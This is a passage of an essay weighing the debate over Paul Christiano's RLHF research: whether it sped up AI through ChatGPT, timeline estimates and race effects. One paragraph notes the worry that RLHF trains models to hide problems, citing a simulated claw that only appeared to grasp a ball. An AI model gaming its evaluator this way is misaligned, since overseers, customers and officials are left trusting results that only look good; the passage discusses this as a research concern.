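The most serious objection came in the comments, which *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* reproduces. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and its success had started a race between Google and Microsoft. One reader estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The reader attributed most of its success to RLHF, arguing that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

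Christiano replied that ChatGPT was a hit because it was easy for anyone to use and because people had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. He thought that training it on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The critic doubted this, because it is harder to produce examples for every situation and because relying on them leaves a company less able to stop the chatbot from saying things it shouldn't.

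OpenAI had trained one earlier model on the model's own most highly rated answers and another with RLHF, which allowed a partial comparison. Christiano thought the difference in quality was real but modest. A commenter suggested that RLHF helps more with avoiding bad answers than with producing good ones, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the bad ones. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved so badly in public that he considered it commercially unviable. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another reader replied that Microsoft had simply done a poor job, since other chatbots trained without RLHF didn't have the same faults. Nobody in the discussion could settle the matter, because the companies hadn't published enough about how they trained these systems.

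The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The critic explained that he estimated total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion 2–5% of the total, a share Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while the critic put the delay at 8 to 16 weeks. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so he thought it had brought AGI at least four to eight weeks closer. Christiano estimated that his own work had brought it closer by a few days.

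Losing a few weeks would be worthwhile if RLHF made later safety research much better. But the critic was most worried about the number of companies in the race, which a figure in weeks doesn't measure. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the companies then in the lead and would make regulation harder. Christiano conceded that more people entering the field probably mattered more than the change in dates. He also thought it plausible that alerting the public sooner was good. The public warnings of 2023 support him to some extent, since they followed the release of a chatbot made partly with a method from safety research.

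Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if someone else would have done it eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but doing something sooner also brings its harms sooner. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by two years, they can take credit for two extra years of research on its flaws, but they are also responsible for two extra years of commercial use. Christiano's case therefore depends on the research having done more good than the companies' head start did harm, which he judged to be true but did not measure.

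Critics also worried that RLHF would hide problems by training models to stop doing things that look bad. The simulated claw that only seemed to grasp a ball is a small example of the problems that might remain. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak supervisors, and study what goes wrong. His reply addresses the concern about research better than the concern about customers and officials, who see only the finished product.

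The conference paper deserves only part of any blame. OpenAI built ChatGPT using its own method, which it would have known without the NIPS paper. The critic observed that by early 2023 no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF, apart from Anthropic, which largely consisted of the same people. If so, five years of open publication had spread the method surprisingly little, and most of the early acceleration came from doing the research inside a company that could sell the results.

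If side effects like these were large, they could defeat the credibility argument even if its first five premises were true. Respectable papers would bring in researchers and money but shorten the time available to use them. A proponent could respond by publishing only work that passes Christiano's test of helping alignment more than it helps AI in general. But this would exclude some of the papers ML reviewers like best, because reviewers can easily see the value of a method that makes systems more useful. Amodei wanted safety research to be worthwhile even to people with no interest in the long term, and RLHF met that standard so well that companies built products on it.
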